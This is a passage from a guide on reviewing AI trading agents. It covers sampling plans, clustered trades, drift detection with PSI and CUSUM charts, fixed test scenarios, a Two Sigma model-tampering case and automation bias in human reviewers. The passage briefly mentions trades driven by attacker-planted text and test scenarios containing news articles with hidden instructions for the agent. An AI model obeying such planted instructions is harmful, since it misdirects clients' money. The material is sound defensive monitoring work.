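In a simple random sample, every trade has the same chance of selection, so the share of exceptions in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in the population, with no further arithmetic. But a simple random sample of 400 of the firm's trades would contain, on average, 380 routine trades, 18 close to a risk limit and 2 of unusual size or product, so reviewers would learn almost nothing about the trades most likely to cause trouble.

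A stratified sample deals with this by drawing from each group separately. Auditors usually stratify so that each group contains similar items, which can reduce the number they have to test. The firm has another reason, which is that it wants a separate answer for each group. It reviews 200 routine trades, 100 near-limit trades and all 100 exceptional ones:

| Stratum | Trades | Reviewed | Exceptions found | Rate | Estimated exceptions |
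|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 19,000 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 95 |
| Near a risk limit | 900 | 100 | 4 | 4% | 36 |
| Exceptional size or product | 100 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 6 |
| Whole population | 20,000 | 400 | 11 | 0.7% | 137 |

The firm calculates the last column by multiplying each stratum's rate by the number of trades in it. Each reviewed routine trade represents 95 trades, each near-limit trade represents 9, and each exceptional trade represents only itself. The total is 137 exceptions in 20,000 trades, or about 0.7%. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, describes the same procedure for accounting errors in *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), where the auditor projects the errors in each stratum separately and then combines the projections.

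Skipping this step and dividing 11 exceptions by 400 reviews gives a rate of 2.75%, or 550 exceptions in the month, which is four times the proper estimate. The rate is too high because half of the reviews came from two strata that make up only 5% of the trades and have the highest exception rates. The unweighted rate also changes whenever the firm changes its sampling plan. If the firm moves 50 reviews from near-limit trades to routine ones next month, the rate will probably fall even if the agent is no better.

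The estimate of 137 exceptions is still rough, mostly because the routine stratum's estimate is based on a single exception. The exact interval for 1 exception in 200 runs from about 0.01% to 2.75%, or between 2 and roughly 520 exceptions among the 19,000 routine trades. If the other two strata are as estimated, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.8%. The upper end is close to the unweighted rate only by coincidence. Reviewing more near-limit trades would barely narrow this range. Reviewing 1,000 routine trades and finding 5 exceptions would give the same rate of 0.5%, but would narrow the range for that stratum to between about 30 and 220 exceptions.

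In a value-weighted sample, a trade's chance of selection depends on its size. Auditors sample individual dollars and review the transaction that contains each selected dollar. Suppose the firm's routine trades are for $400 each, the near-limit trades for $6,000 and the exceptional ones for $70,000, for a total of $20 million. The reviewer picks a random starting point and takes every 50,000th dollar, which selects 400 dollars. About 152 of them fall in routine trades and 108 in near-limit trades. Every exceptional trade is larger than the $50,000 interval, so the reviewer is certain to pick all 100, some of them twice. This gives about 360 different trades, in proportions similar to those in the stratified plan.

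Value-weighted sampling suits a firm that wants to know how much money was in trades that should not have happened. If the 137 estimated exceptions are typical in size for their strata, they add up to $674,000, or 3.4% of the money traded. The exception rate is still 0.7% because it measures the share of trades. A report should make clear which figure it gives. To estimate the exception rate from a value-weighted sample, the firm would have to weight each trade by the inverse of its chance of selection, as it did with the strata.

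For a first review programme, stratification is probably the better choice. It is easier to explain, lets the firm group trades by more than size, and gives a separate result for each group. Size is only a rough guide to harm, since a $300 purchase based on text an attacker planted may matter more than a $70,000 purchase that exceeded its limit by a few dollars.

### Trades that come in groups

An AI agent often trades in batches. One decision to rebalance an account might produce ten trades, all based on the same prompt and the same view of the client's holdings. Since one decision record covers the whole batch, a reviewer who has to check 300 trades may be tempted to pick 30 batches at random and review all ten trades in each.

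Those 300 reviews contain much less information than 300 separate draws, because trades in a batch tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

In this formula, *m* is the number of trades in a group and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the results of trades in the same group. The correlation is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if the whole group always passes or fails together. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 reviews then give about as much information as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, reviews of independent trades.

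A correlation of 0.5 is strong but plausible for an agent. At that correlation, if 1% of all trades are exceptions and a reviewer finds one in a batch of ten, each of the other nine trades has about a 50% chance of being an exception too. An agent that misreads the client's holdings could easily produce a higher correlation.

If all 300 trades pass, a reviewer who ignores the batches will claim to have ruled out failure rates above 1%, but treating the sample as 55 trades rules out only rates above about 5.3%. The AUASB gives a similar reason for rejecting block selection, in which an auditor takes a run of neighbouring items, such as everything from one week. Items in a sequence tend to resemble one another and differ from items elsewhere.

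The simplest solution is to draw individual trades from the full list, as the hash method does. The ordinary formulas then hold for that month's trades even if the exceptions occur in batches, because each draw is equally likely to pick any trade. This is slower, because the reviewer has to open nearly 300 decision records instead of 30. Batches also make the result less reliable for predicting next month, when one bad prompt could produce a hundred exceptions at once.

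### How reviewers spoil a good sample

A firm should start from the exception rate it wants to rule out and work out the number of reviews from that. Many firms instead review a fixed percentage of trades because this sounds proportionate, but the sample can then be too small or too large. Under a 2% rule, a firm with 20,000 trades reviews 400, which is reasonable. A firm with 500 trades reviews only 10, and if 25 of its trades are exceptions, it has a 60% chance of finding none. To rule out that 5% rate, it would need about 56 reviews, almost as many as a much larger firm would need. A firm with two million trades would have to review 40,000, far more than it needs for most purposes.

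The percentage of money checked can mislead in a similar way. In an AICPA example, five large purchases total $1.6 million and 400 small ones total $400,000. An auditor who checks the five has covered 80% of the money, but whether to sample the other 400 depends on the risk in the remaining $400,000.

Replacing sampled trades that are hard to check distorts the result more. Suppose 6 of the 300 sampled trades have no usable decision record. The reviewer replaces them with six others, finds no problems, and reports an exception rate below 1%. If the six count as exceptions, the rate is 2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 4.3%. Trades with missing records are also more likely than most to have problems. The PCAOB says that auditors who can't test an item or find a suitable alternative test should ordinarily count it as a departure from the control, and the FRC requires this.

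The FRC does require a replacement when the test doesn't apply to the item, as with a cheque that someone properly cancelled before use. The equivalent here would be a trade placed by hand that the broker's list wrongly marked as AI-initiated. The reviewer should take the next trade in the hash order, so that nobody chooses the substitute, and record why the first one didn't belong.

Reviewers may also want to dismiss an exception as a one-off. In the stratified sample, the single routine exception might have happened during a brief outage at a news provider, and a manager could argue that it shouldn't count. Leaving it out would cut the estimate from 137 exceptions to 42. The FRC allows auditors to treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work gives them a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the population. The AICPA notes that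 an error with an unusual cause may be a sign of other errors with unusual causes. Practice is looser. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that its staff treat errors as isolated in less than half of the cases where they use sampling, and need no outside approval to do so, while another said that its policy forbids it.

Stopping early is harder to recognise as a mistake because each step can look correct. Suppose a reviewer wants to rule out a 5% exception rate. A sample of 59 with no exceptions does this, as does a sample of 93 with one, 124 with two, or 153 with three, provided the reviewer chose the size beforehand. Now suppose the reviewer instead stops at 59 if there are no exceptions, continues to 93 if there is one, and so on up to 153. An agent with a true rate of exactly 5% then has four chances to pass and will do so about 11% of the time, more than double the 5% risk the reviewer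 expects.

When the answer is already clear, a reviewer has good reason to stop early rather than read 200 more trades. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that allows this, adapted from election auditing to estimate what share of a company's recorded money is misstated. The auditor calculates a new interval after every item, and the chance that even one of these intervals misses the true share is at most 5%, or another level the auditor sets. The auditor can therefore check the result at any point and stop once the interval is narrow enough.

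The method uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the misstated share, a gambler starts with $1 and bets against that value as each result comes in. If the value is the true one, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore discard a value as soon as its gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. In exchange for being able to check after every result, the auditor gets an interval that tends to be wider than an ordinary one for the same number of items.

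Shekhar and colleagues also use an AI system's guesses about which items are wrong to steer the sampling or tighten the interval. If the guesses are good, the auditor needs fewer reviews. Their method for tightening the interval stops relying on guesses that turn out to be useless, so a poor model does not make the result wrong. A firm could apply it to trades by scoring each exception as 1 and each pass as 0, with a second AI model supplying the guesses. A statistician would need to set this up, and most firms would do better at first to fix the sample size and stick to it.

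### Rare trades that cost a great deal

Random sampling works well for measuring common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose that in each of two trades, out of the month's 20,000, the agent sold options for $400 and the client then lost $500,000 when the stock jumped. A random sample of 400 trades has only a 4% chance of including either one. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the firm would have to review about 15,500 trades.

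If none of the 400 sampled trades is a disaster, the firm can only rule out a disaster rate above about 0.75%. That still allows for up to 149 disasters, which would cost clients nearly $75 million at $500,000 each. The exception rate is also a poor guide to disasters, because two of them add only 0.01 percentage points to it. If the month's other 137 exceptions cost clients $50 each, they total $6,850, compared with $1 million for the two disasters.

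The firm should review every trade like these. Auditors do the same with large items. The PCAOB tells them to examine any item for which they can't justify accepting the risk of sampling, such as one that could contain an error larger than the total error they will tolerate. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues either require or encourage this. The fully reviewed trades form a stratum with no sampling uncertainty, like the 100 exceptional trades in the firm's plan.

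Dangerous trades are hard to recognise. Sorting by order value would have put the two option sales among the routine trades, since each was worth only $400, and a value-weighted sample would almost certainly have missed them too. It is better to have a program calculate how much each trade could lose if, for example, the stock moved 30% against the client, and send every trade with a possible loss above a set amount to a reviewer. An option sale that could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars would then go to the top of the list.

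A program can check all 20,000 trades for permitted products, position limits and the agent's authority to trade, so these tests need no sampling. Reviewers can then sample trades for the tests that require judgement, such as whether a trade fits the client's objective. They should still recompute the position limits independently for the trades in their sample.

If a single trade can lose a client $500,000, the firm also needs a pre-trade control that blocks it, and should use the review to check that the control works. A cap on how much the agent can lose in any one account is the best protection against dangers nobody has thought of.

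## Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the system's inputs, behaviour or error rate, away from what the firm approved. A month's random sample shows how often the agent went wrong that month, but the agent, its instructions and the market can all change before the next sample. The firm needs to notice drift soon after it starts and then find the cause, since going back to an old model version won't help if the drift came from a change in the market.

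### Four sources of drift

Sometimes an agent's trading changes only because the market inputs do. An agent that buys $100 of ROAR on any day when the price falls 2% might buy twice in a calm month and nine times in a turbulent one, spending $900 instead of $200 under the same instruction.

An agent that doesn't adjust when markets become more volatile can become more dangerous. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,400 positions that crypto-trading agents had opened and closed, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The agents' median leverage, which is the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile sixth of cases, although prices were nearly six times as volatile in the latter. Forced closures, which happen when losses have used up most of the backing money,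 made up 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth and 4.3% in the most volatile, a difference that a reviewer tracking only leverage would have missed.

The relation between inputs and good decisions can also change, which is known as concept drift. Suppose news of a supply contract has usually meant higher revenue for companies like ROAR. Then companies start announcing non-binding agreements in the same language. The agent reads the articles as accurately as before and keeps buying, but the articles are no longer a good reason to buy. FINRA mentions outdated training data as one cause of concept drift.

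The system itself may change through a model update, a prompt edit or a new tool. Even a small change to a tool can have a large effect. Barton and colleagues studied agents that saw a list of the three assets with the biggest price gains. The agents picked the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out. A programmer who extended the list to five would therefore change what the agents buy without touching the model or the prompt.

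Finally, the mandate may change without the system reflecting it. For example, a client might lower the cap on any single stock from 5% to 4%, and the firm might update the mandate but not the agent's prompt. The agent would then keep buying up to 5%, as it did when its trades were passing review. Barton and colleagues describe an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that had already been deleted, and it was still citing that text three weeks later.

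### Setting a baseline

To recognise a change, the firm needs a baseline record of how the approved system normally behaves. The baseline should come from a period when the model, prompt and tools stayed the same and reviewers were sampling the trades. For each task, the firm records the order sizes, the number of trades per account, the products, and how long the agent holds a position. It also records how often pre-trade controls block an order, how often people reject a proposal, and the exception rate. The baseline should include market conditions too, because figures from a calm market are a poor guide to how the system normally behaves in a volatile one.

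A backtest, in which the agent trades on historical data, makes a bad baseline because the language model may have learned in training how those markets turned out. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by 51% to 62% when the test moved past the end of the models' training data. If a firm used such a backtest as its baseline, severe drift would appear in the first month of live trading even if nothing had changed.

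The firm should also compare each month with a fixed baseline, not only with the month before. Suppose large orders make up 20% of the total and their share grows by two percentage points a month. No single month looks unusual, but after a year the share is 44%. The firm should keep the baseline fixed until it approves a change to the system, and should retain the old baseline when it sets a new one.

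An unchanged system's trading still varies from week to week. The share of large orders might range from 17% to 23% over twelve ordinary weeks, so a week at 22% would not be evidence of drift. Replays of a saved decision can also give different results, and the firm should measure how often they do before a version goes live.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares sampling an unchanged model twice to checking a laboratory scale by weighing the same object twice. The two samples should show no difference on average, and the scatter between them shows how much apparent drift is only noise. Without this check, a firm can't interpret a difference between two versions of a model.

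### How consistent trading agents are

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaForgeBench*, ran one of the most direct tests of run-to-run variation. Six models made one decision a day about Bitcoin throughout 2025. They could put all their money in, sell everything, or hold. Each model went through the year five times with the same prompts and data, and with the setting that controls randomness at zero. These are the results for five of the models:

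| Model | Average agreement between runs | Days on which runs disagreed | Returns across the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 40% | −20% to +5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 54% | −40% to +10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 79% | 66% | −30% to +10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | about 76% | 88% | −40% to −10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 96% | nearly −50% to about 0% |

Even GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, had a 25-percentage-point gap in returns between its best and worst runs. The high agreement between its runs is less impressive than it looks, because it held on more than 80% of days, and runs that rarely trade will usually agree. The all-or-nothing rule exaggerates the spread in returns, since one different decision moves the whole account. All of these models are now out of date.

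Barton and colleagues tested newer models on 280 situations from their own trading records. They removed the option of doing nothing and gave each model every situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. The choices that varied performed no worse than those that didn't. The agents' strategies were loosely worded, so several trades could satisfy them.

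This means a changed decision isn't necessarily a mistake. It also limits what a firm can learn from comparing versions. If an updated Claude Fable 5 made a different choice in a quarter of these situations, the old version's choices might vary just as much between repeated runs.

Variation is much smaller in some setups. The trading experiment in *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) ran a model on the researchers' own machines, with software that removes the usual sources of randomness. Identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that two small models with randomness set to zero were perfectly consistent on financial tasks across 16 runs per condition. A firm that hosts its own model can therefore detect much smaller changes, but its model may be weaker than the best ones vendors sell.

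In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent models what share of a household's savings should be in stocks. Repeating a prompt word for word changed the answer by an average of only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing the household's answer to a question about risk with a different answer the same person gave two years later changed the advice by 24 to 35 points.

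In that survey, 41% of people changed their answer over the two years. A firm that asks all its clients to update their risk questionnaires in January could therefore see a burst of unusual trades in February. The burst would look like the result of a faulty model update, although the agent was only responding to new inputs.

### New versions and new markets

Hosted models can change without an announcement. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on how one model's judgements shape another agent's preferences. Eight runs in May 2026 using a dated version of GPT-4o found a strong effect, but none of the eight runs in June found one, despite using the same protocol and version name. The paper concludes that a silent update was the only plausible explanation. This is one case and not about trading, but it suggests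 that recording a version name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a smaller incident in which code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. This could be ordinary variation, so a firm needs to measure how much results normally vary before it treats a change as drift.

A change in market conditions can alter an agent's results just as sharply. Li, Kim and colleagues' *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) backtested language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, and found them too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. *LLM-Powered Multi-Agent System for Automated Crypto Portfolio Management* (2025) compares several designs of crypto agent. Those given ready-made technical indicators did best over 27 weeks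 of rising prices but lost the most over 15 weeks of falling prices, when two of them lost 44% and 47%.

An agent's returns can vary far more from month to month than between runs of the same month. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), an agent with fixed instructions returned 1.9% in January 2025 and 4.2% in September. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.15 percentage points in January and 0.52 in September. A change in profit is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed, and a firm should look at the agent's decisions first.

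### Measuring a shift with the population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) summarises how far a set of shares has moved from its baseline. Lenders have long used it to check whether new loan applicants resemble the ones on whom they built a credit score. For each group, the firm subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. It then adds up the groups:

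PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose an agent's orders used to be 50% small, 30% medium and 20% large, and are now 30% small, 30% medium and 40% large.

| Order size | Baseline share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 40% | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
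| Total | | | | | 0.241 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and above 0.25 a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes these cut-offs to Lewis, who wrote an early textbook on credit scoring. On this scale, the agent shows only a small change, even though its share of large orders has doubled.

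The cut-offs are weak because they ignore the number of trades and the number of groups the firm divides them into, both of which affect how large the PSI gets by chance. If the firm compares two samples of 100 trades using ten equal groups, the PSI will exceed 0.25 nearly one time in five even if the agent hasn't changed. With three groups, this happens about once in 500 comparisons. With 20,000 trades in each period and three groups, chance alone will rarely push the PSI above 0.001, so a PSI of 0.05 is certainly a real change, even if it falls below the customary cut-offs.

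The PSI also doesn't measure whether a real change is important. Suppose option sales rise from 0.5% of trades to 3%. In a month of 20,000 trades, that is an increase from 100 risky trades to 600, but the PSI is about 0.045, which counts as no substantial change.

If a group was empty in the baseline, the index becomes infinite. This will happen the first time an agent trades a new product, which the firm should flag with a separate check anyway.

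The firm should instead calculate the population stability index (PSI) for each pair of ordinary weeks in its baseline period and investigate when a later value falls well outside the range of those results. It should set separate limits on dangerous products. The PSI is then a convenient way to scan dozens of measures for the few that someone should review.

### Adding up evidence with a CUSUM chart

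A program can measure the size of every order, but someone has to review a trade to find exceptions in the tests that need judgement. The hypothetical firm reviews about 50 routine trades a week, and normally 0.5% of them are exceptions. If the rate rises to 2%, reviewers will find about one exception a week instead of one every four weeks, a change too small to detect reliably from a single week's results.

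A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of such weak evidence. The firm first picks the normal rate, here 0.5%, and the worse rate it wants to detect, here 2%. After each review it updates the total:

1. An exception is four times as likely at the 2% rate as at the 0.5% rate, so it adds ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005), or 1.386.
2. A pass is slightly less likely at the 2% rate, so it adds ln(0.98 ÷ 0.995), which means subtracting 0.015.
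3. If the total falls below zero, the firm resets it to zero. Otherwise a long run of good trades would build up credit that could hide a later problem.
4. If the total reaches 4, the firm investigates.

One exception takes the total from zero to 1.386, and about 91 passes bring it back to zero. If three more exceptions occur within the next hundred or so trades, the total goes above 4.

At a true rate of 2%, the total rises by an average of 0.02 × 1.386 − 0.98 × 0.015, or about 0.013 per trade. Dividing 4 by the unrounded figure gives roughly 310 reviewed trades, or six weeks at 50 a week. This estimate is slightly too high because it ignores the reset at zero. A full calculation gives an average of about 280 trades, or 5.6 weeks.

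During those 5.6 weeks the agent makes about 25,300 routine trades. At the 2% rate, 507 of them will be exceptions, compared with 127 at the normal rate. The agent therefore makes about 380 more bad trades than normal before the alarm, and reviewers will have seen only five or six exceptions in total.

The firm could lower the alarm level to catch the problem sooner, but it would then get more alarms when nothing is wrong:

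| Alarm level | Average reviews before detection | Extra exceptions meanwhile | Average reviews between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 (4 weeks) | 275 | 3,500 (16 months) |
| 4 | 280 (5.6 weeks) | 380 | 10,000 (nearly 4 years) |
| 5 | 360 (7 weeks) | 490 | nearly 30,000 (about 11 years) |

At one false alarm per chart every four years, a firm that keeps twelve charts for different tasks will get one about every four months. If an investigation takes two days, the firm can manage that and might well prefer a level of 3, but it might not if every alarm means suspending the agent.

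Doubling the reviews to 100 a week would halve the extra exceptions to about 190. The number of reviewed trades between false alarms would stay the same, so false alarms would come twice as often. At half an hour per trade, the added reviews would take another 25 hours a week.

The chart is best at detecting a change at least as large as the one it was designed for. If the exception rate jumps to 10%, the chart raises an alarm in less than a week on average. If the rate rises only to 1%, detection takes about 1,200 reviews, or nearly six months. Three exceptions in a row are enough to trigger an alarm, so the firm should enter individually sampled trades. Otherwise, one bad batch of ten could trigger it.

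A simpler rule, investigating whenever a month's 200 routine reviews turn up four or more exceptions, does almost as well. It produces false alarms about as rarely as a CUSUM with a level of 4. When the exception rate is 2%, the rule catches the problem in only 57% of months, so detection takes about 350 reviews on average, even if the rate rises on the first day of a month. A firm with no statistician could reasonably start with the monthly count.

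Either rule is better than running a new significance test every week and reacting to the first low result. Barton and colleagues saw the p-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) of one of their findings go from 0.0067 to 0.19, then to 0.0277 as data came in. Anyone who had stopped at the first figure would have been far too confident.

### Fixed test scenarios

A CUSUM chart needs weeks of real trades to detect drift, and some of those trades will be bad. The firm can catch a faulty update before it reaches clients by keeping a set of test scenarios and running the agent on them after every change. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends this, along with pinning one model version for each review cycle.

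The firm's own decision records are a good source of scenarios. The set should include ordinary trades, trades close to each limit, and every past exception whose cause the firm has fixed. It should also include cases the firm hopes never to see, such as a news article with hidden instructions for the agent or a price feed that stopped an hour ago. Some scenarios have only one acceptable decision, such as refusing to exceed the 5% cap. The firm should block the update if the agent gets any of these wrong.

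For the rest, the firm can count how often the decision changes. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift between two versions as the probability that a request leads to a different outcome, and estimates it on a fixed set of cases. For example, if a firm runs the approved version twice on 200 scenarios, the two runs might differ on 12, or 6%, while the updated version differs from the approved one on 30, or 15%. A gap of five percentage points between two such rates could easily arise by chance, but the nine-point gap here is probably real.

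Somebody then has to read the 30 changed decisions. Perhaps 18 correct an earlier mistake, 8 replace one acceptable trade with another, and 4 are new mistakes. The update might be good overall, but the four mistakes could share a cause that would affect hundreds of live trades. *RADE* also warns that this count misses changes within an outcome. If both versions buy ROAR but the new one buys five times as much, the outcome is "buy" in both cases and the change isn't counted, so the firm should compare the security and the amount as well.

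An average over all the scenarios can also hide a problem. In Kaplan's experiments with two small models, harmful training clearly changed some kinds of behaviour, but an overall score would have missed the shift. The firm should report results for each task separately. It can also check that the scenarios work by deliberately changing a copy of the prompt, for example by raising the cap from 5% to 8%. If the results stay the same, the scenarios aren't testing the cap.

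The tests have to use the same settings as live trading. Kaplan took a model that reasons before answering and trained it on medical advice, some of it harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model still answered test questions about as well as one trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan turned off the model's reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A firm that shortens an agent's reasoning to save money should treat this as a system change and rerun the scenarios.

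Since vendors can update a model silently, the firm should also run the scenarios on a schedule, perhaps weekly, even when nobody has reported a change. The cost is small. Barton and colleagues paid $8.25 to run 416 trading situations through a cheap model and $203.61 to run them through Claude Fable 5. The firm should add some new scenarios each time, because engineers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 200 cases may not improve how it handles any others.

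A new version of the model also makes the old baseline unreliable. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent as soon as the vendor changes the model, then testing it and building a new baseline before reinstating it. That is sensible for an agent that trades without approval. For one that only makes recommendations, a firm could instead require closer human checks until the tests are done.

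### Telling a changed market from a changed agent

Suppose the exception rate on news-based trades rose from 3% in spring to 9% in autumn. Over the same months, the vendor updated the model and the market fell. Live results can't separate the effects of these two changes. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) has the same problem. In its live test, DeepSeek's stock picks beat the market by 0.64% in the first part and by 3.2% in the second. The paper suggests that model updates improved the picks, but market conditions also differed between the two periods.

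If the firm kept a frozen copy of the spring version, it can tell whether exceptions rose between spring and autumn because of new conditions or because of an update. It runs both versions on a sample of spring cases and a sample of autumn cases, using the saved inputs. If both versions have exception rates of about 3% on the spring cases and 9% on the autumn cases, the new conditions caused the rise. If the spring version stays near 3% on both samples and the autumn version near 9%, the update caused it. Many of the two versions' decisions will be identical, so reviewers have to judge those only once.

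The same replays, with a little more evidence, help to distinguish all four sources of drift:

| What changed | Current version on old cases | Frozen version on new cases | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market inputs | Decides as before | Matches the current version | Prices, volatility or news differ from the baseline |
| Relation between inputs and good decisions | Decides as before | Matches the current version | Inputs look familiar, but the decisions work out worse over many trades |
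| System | Decides differently | Differs from the current version | A change in the model, prompt or tools, perhaps unannounced |
| Mandate | Decides as before | Matches the current version | Trades comply with the old mandate but not the new one |

Two versions match if they differ from each other no more than one version differs from itself across replays of the same case. For models as variable as the Qwen3.7 pair, the comparison may need several replays of each case and may still be inconclusive.

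The replays also have to distinguish changes in the agent from changes in its tools. Khatchadourian recommends changing one component at a time and keeping the rest fixed. If the firm suspects that a new version of its news search caused the drift, it should run the current model with the old search results and then with the new ones.

If the vendor has retired the spring version, the firm can still compare the current version with the spring version's saved decisions, but it cannot run the autumn half of the test. This is a good reason to run the scenarios several times while the approved version is still available and to save every result.

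### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

All of this assumes that the firm knows which version it approved and that nobody has secretly altered the live one. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Jian Wu, a model developer at the investment manager Two Sigma, secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma used the models to predict how securities would perform and to decide what to trade for clients.

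Wu allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, when the changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. The changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. Wu's pay depended partly on the models, and the SEC alleges that the scheme brought in millions of dollars. The SEC says the scheme harmed certain clients by at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time.

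The SEC had already settled with Two Sigma itself in January 2025. In its order, the SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in the firm's models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

Reviewing trades one at a time would probably not have exposed the changes. A purchase based on a copied forecast can be within every limit, in a permitted product and at a good price. The damage came from many models making the same bet while the firm believed their forecasts were independent.

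Comparing the live models with frozen copies would have been a much better test. Forecasting models of this kind can usually be made to give the same answer every time, so even a small unexplained difference would be worth investigating. The firm could also have tracked the correlation between the models' forecasts. If two models normally have a correlation of 0.3 and it rises to 0.95, the firm should find out why, whether or not the trades are making money.

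An AI agent's prompt is easier to edit than a forecasting model, and changing one sentence can have a large effect. The firm should store a hash of the approved prompt, settings and tool definitions, and have a program compare it with a hash of the live version every day. People who can edit the agent should not be able to edit the stored hash, the frozen copy or the test scenarios.

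## Who reviews the trades, and how often they are wrong

So far, the hypothetical firm's figures have been calculated as if its reviewers judged every trade correctly. In experiments, people checking automated decisions miss many faults, sometimes more than half, and AI models also make mistakes. The firm has to choose a reviewer for each test, measure how often that reviewer is wrong, and correct its exception rate for those errors.

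### What people, software and AI models can each check

Rule-based software compares recorded data with fixed rules. An AI model can also read the client's objectives and the news article behind a trade. A person can do both, slowly, and can ask a question that nobody wrote down beforehand. The seven tests divide roughly like this:

| Test | Rule-based software | AI model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
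| Authority | Every trade | Not needed | Unclear or disputed permissions |
| Permitted product | Every trade | Suggests a class for new products | Confirms the class |
| Risk limits | Every trade | Should not do the arithmetic | Recomputes a sample |
| Fit with objective | Only what the mandate states in numbers | First reading | Decides |
| Information | Only the age of the data | Compares the stated reason with the saved documents | Decides doubtful cases |
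| Execution | Every trade with a benchmark | Not needed | Trades without a good benchmark |
| Conflicts | Products on the list of payments | Looks for steering in prompts and product lists | Finds out who pays whom |

Software costs money to write but almost nothing to run on each trade. Running a language model on the firm's 20,000 monthly trades would cost about $400 to $9,800 at the prices Barton and colleagues paid per trading situation, or more if the decision records are long. The 10,000 hours of human review would cost $600,000 at $60 an hour.

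The obvious arrangement is to run the software on every trade, have an AI model apply the tests that need judgement and flag trades that fail, and have people read the flagged trades. People should also read a random sample of the unflagged trades to learn what the model misses.

### Independence from the trading desk

A reviewer is independent if nobody who built the agent or earns money from its trades can influence the verdict. An independent human reviewer reports to a manager outside the trading business and has a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's results. Independent review software uses code and data separate from the agent's.

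Reviewers still care about the firm's interests after moving to another department. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues followed an experiment on hiring and lending with interviews and workshops (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people took part in these sessions, but the finding is believable. Written tests help because a reviewer can point to the 5% cap instead of defending a personal opinion to a colleague.

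An AI reviewer can't be held accountable for its verdicts. The law firm Cahill's *AI Model Validation in Regulated Financial Firms* suggests that brokers treat AI systems as participants in the chain of supervision, with a named supervisor who remains accountable for approving their output.

### How well people check automated decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated result and discount evidence against it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured it on a task that resembles checking a decision record. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI system, and asked whether the figure was correct. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors they could recognize only by applying the written definitions.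 A trade reviewer would probably catch a wrong price more easily than a purchase that doesn't fit the mandate.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect.

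These were online workers who spent less than a minute on each table. Professionals might do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own job. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

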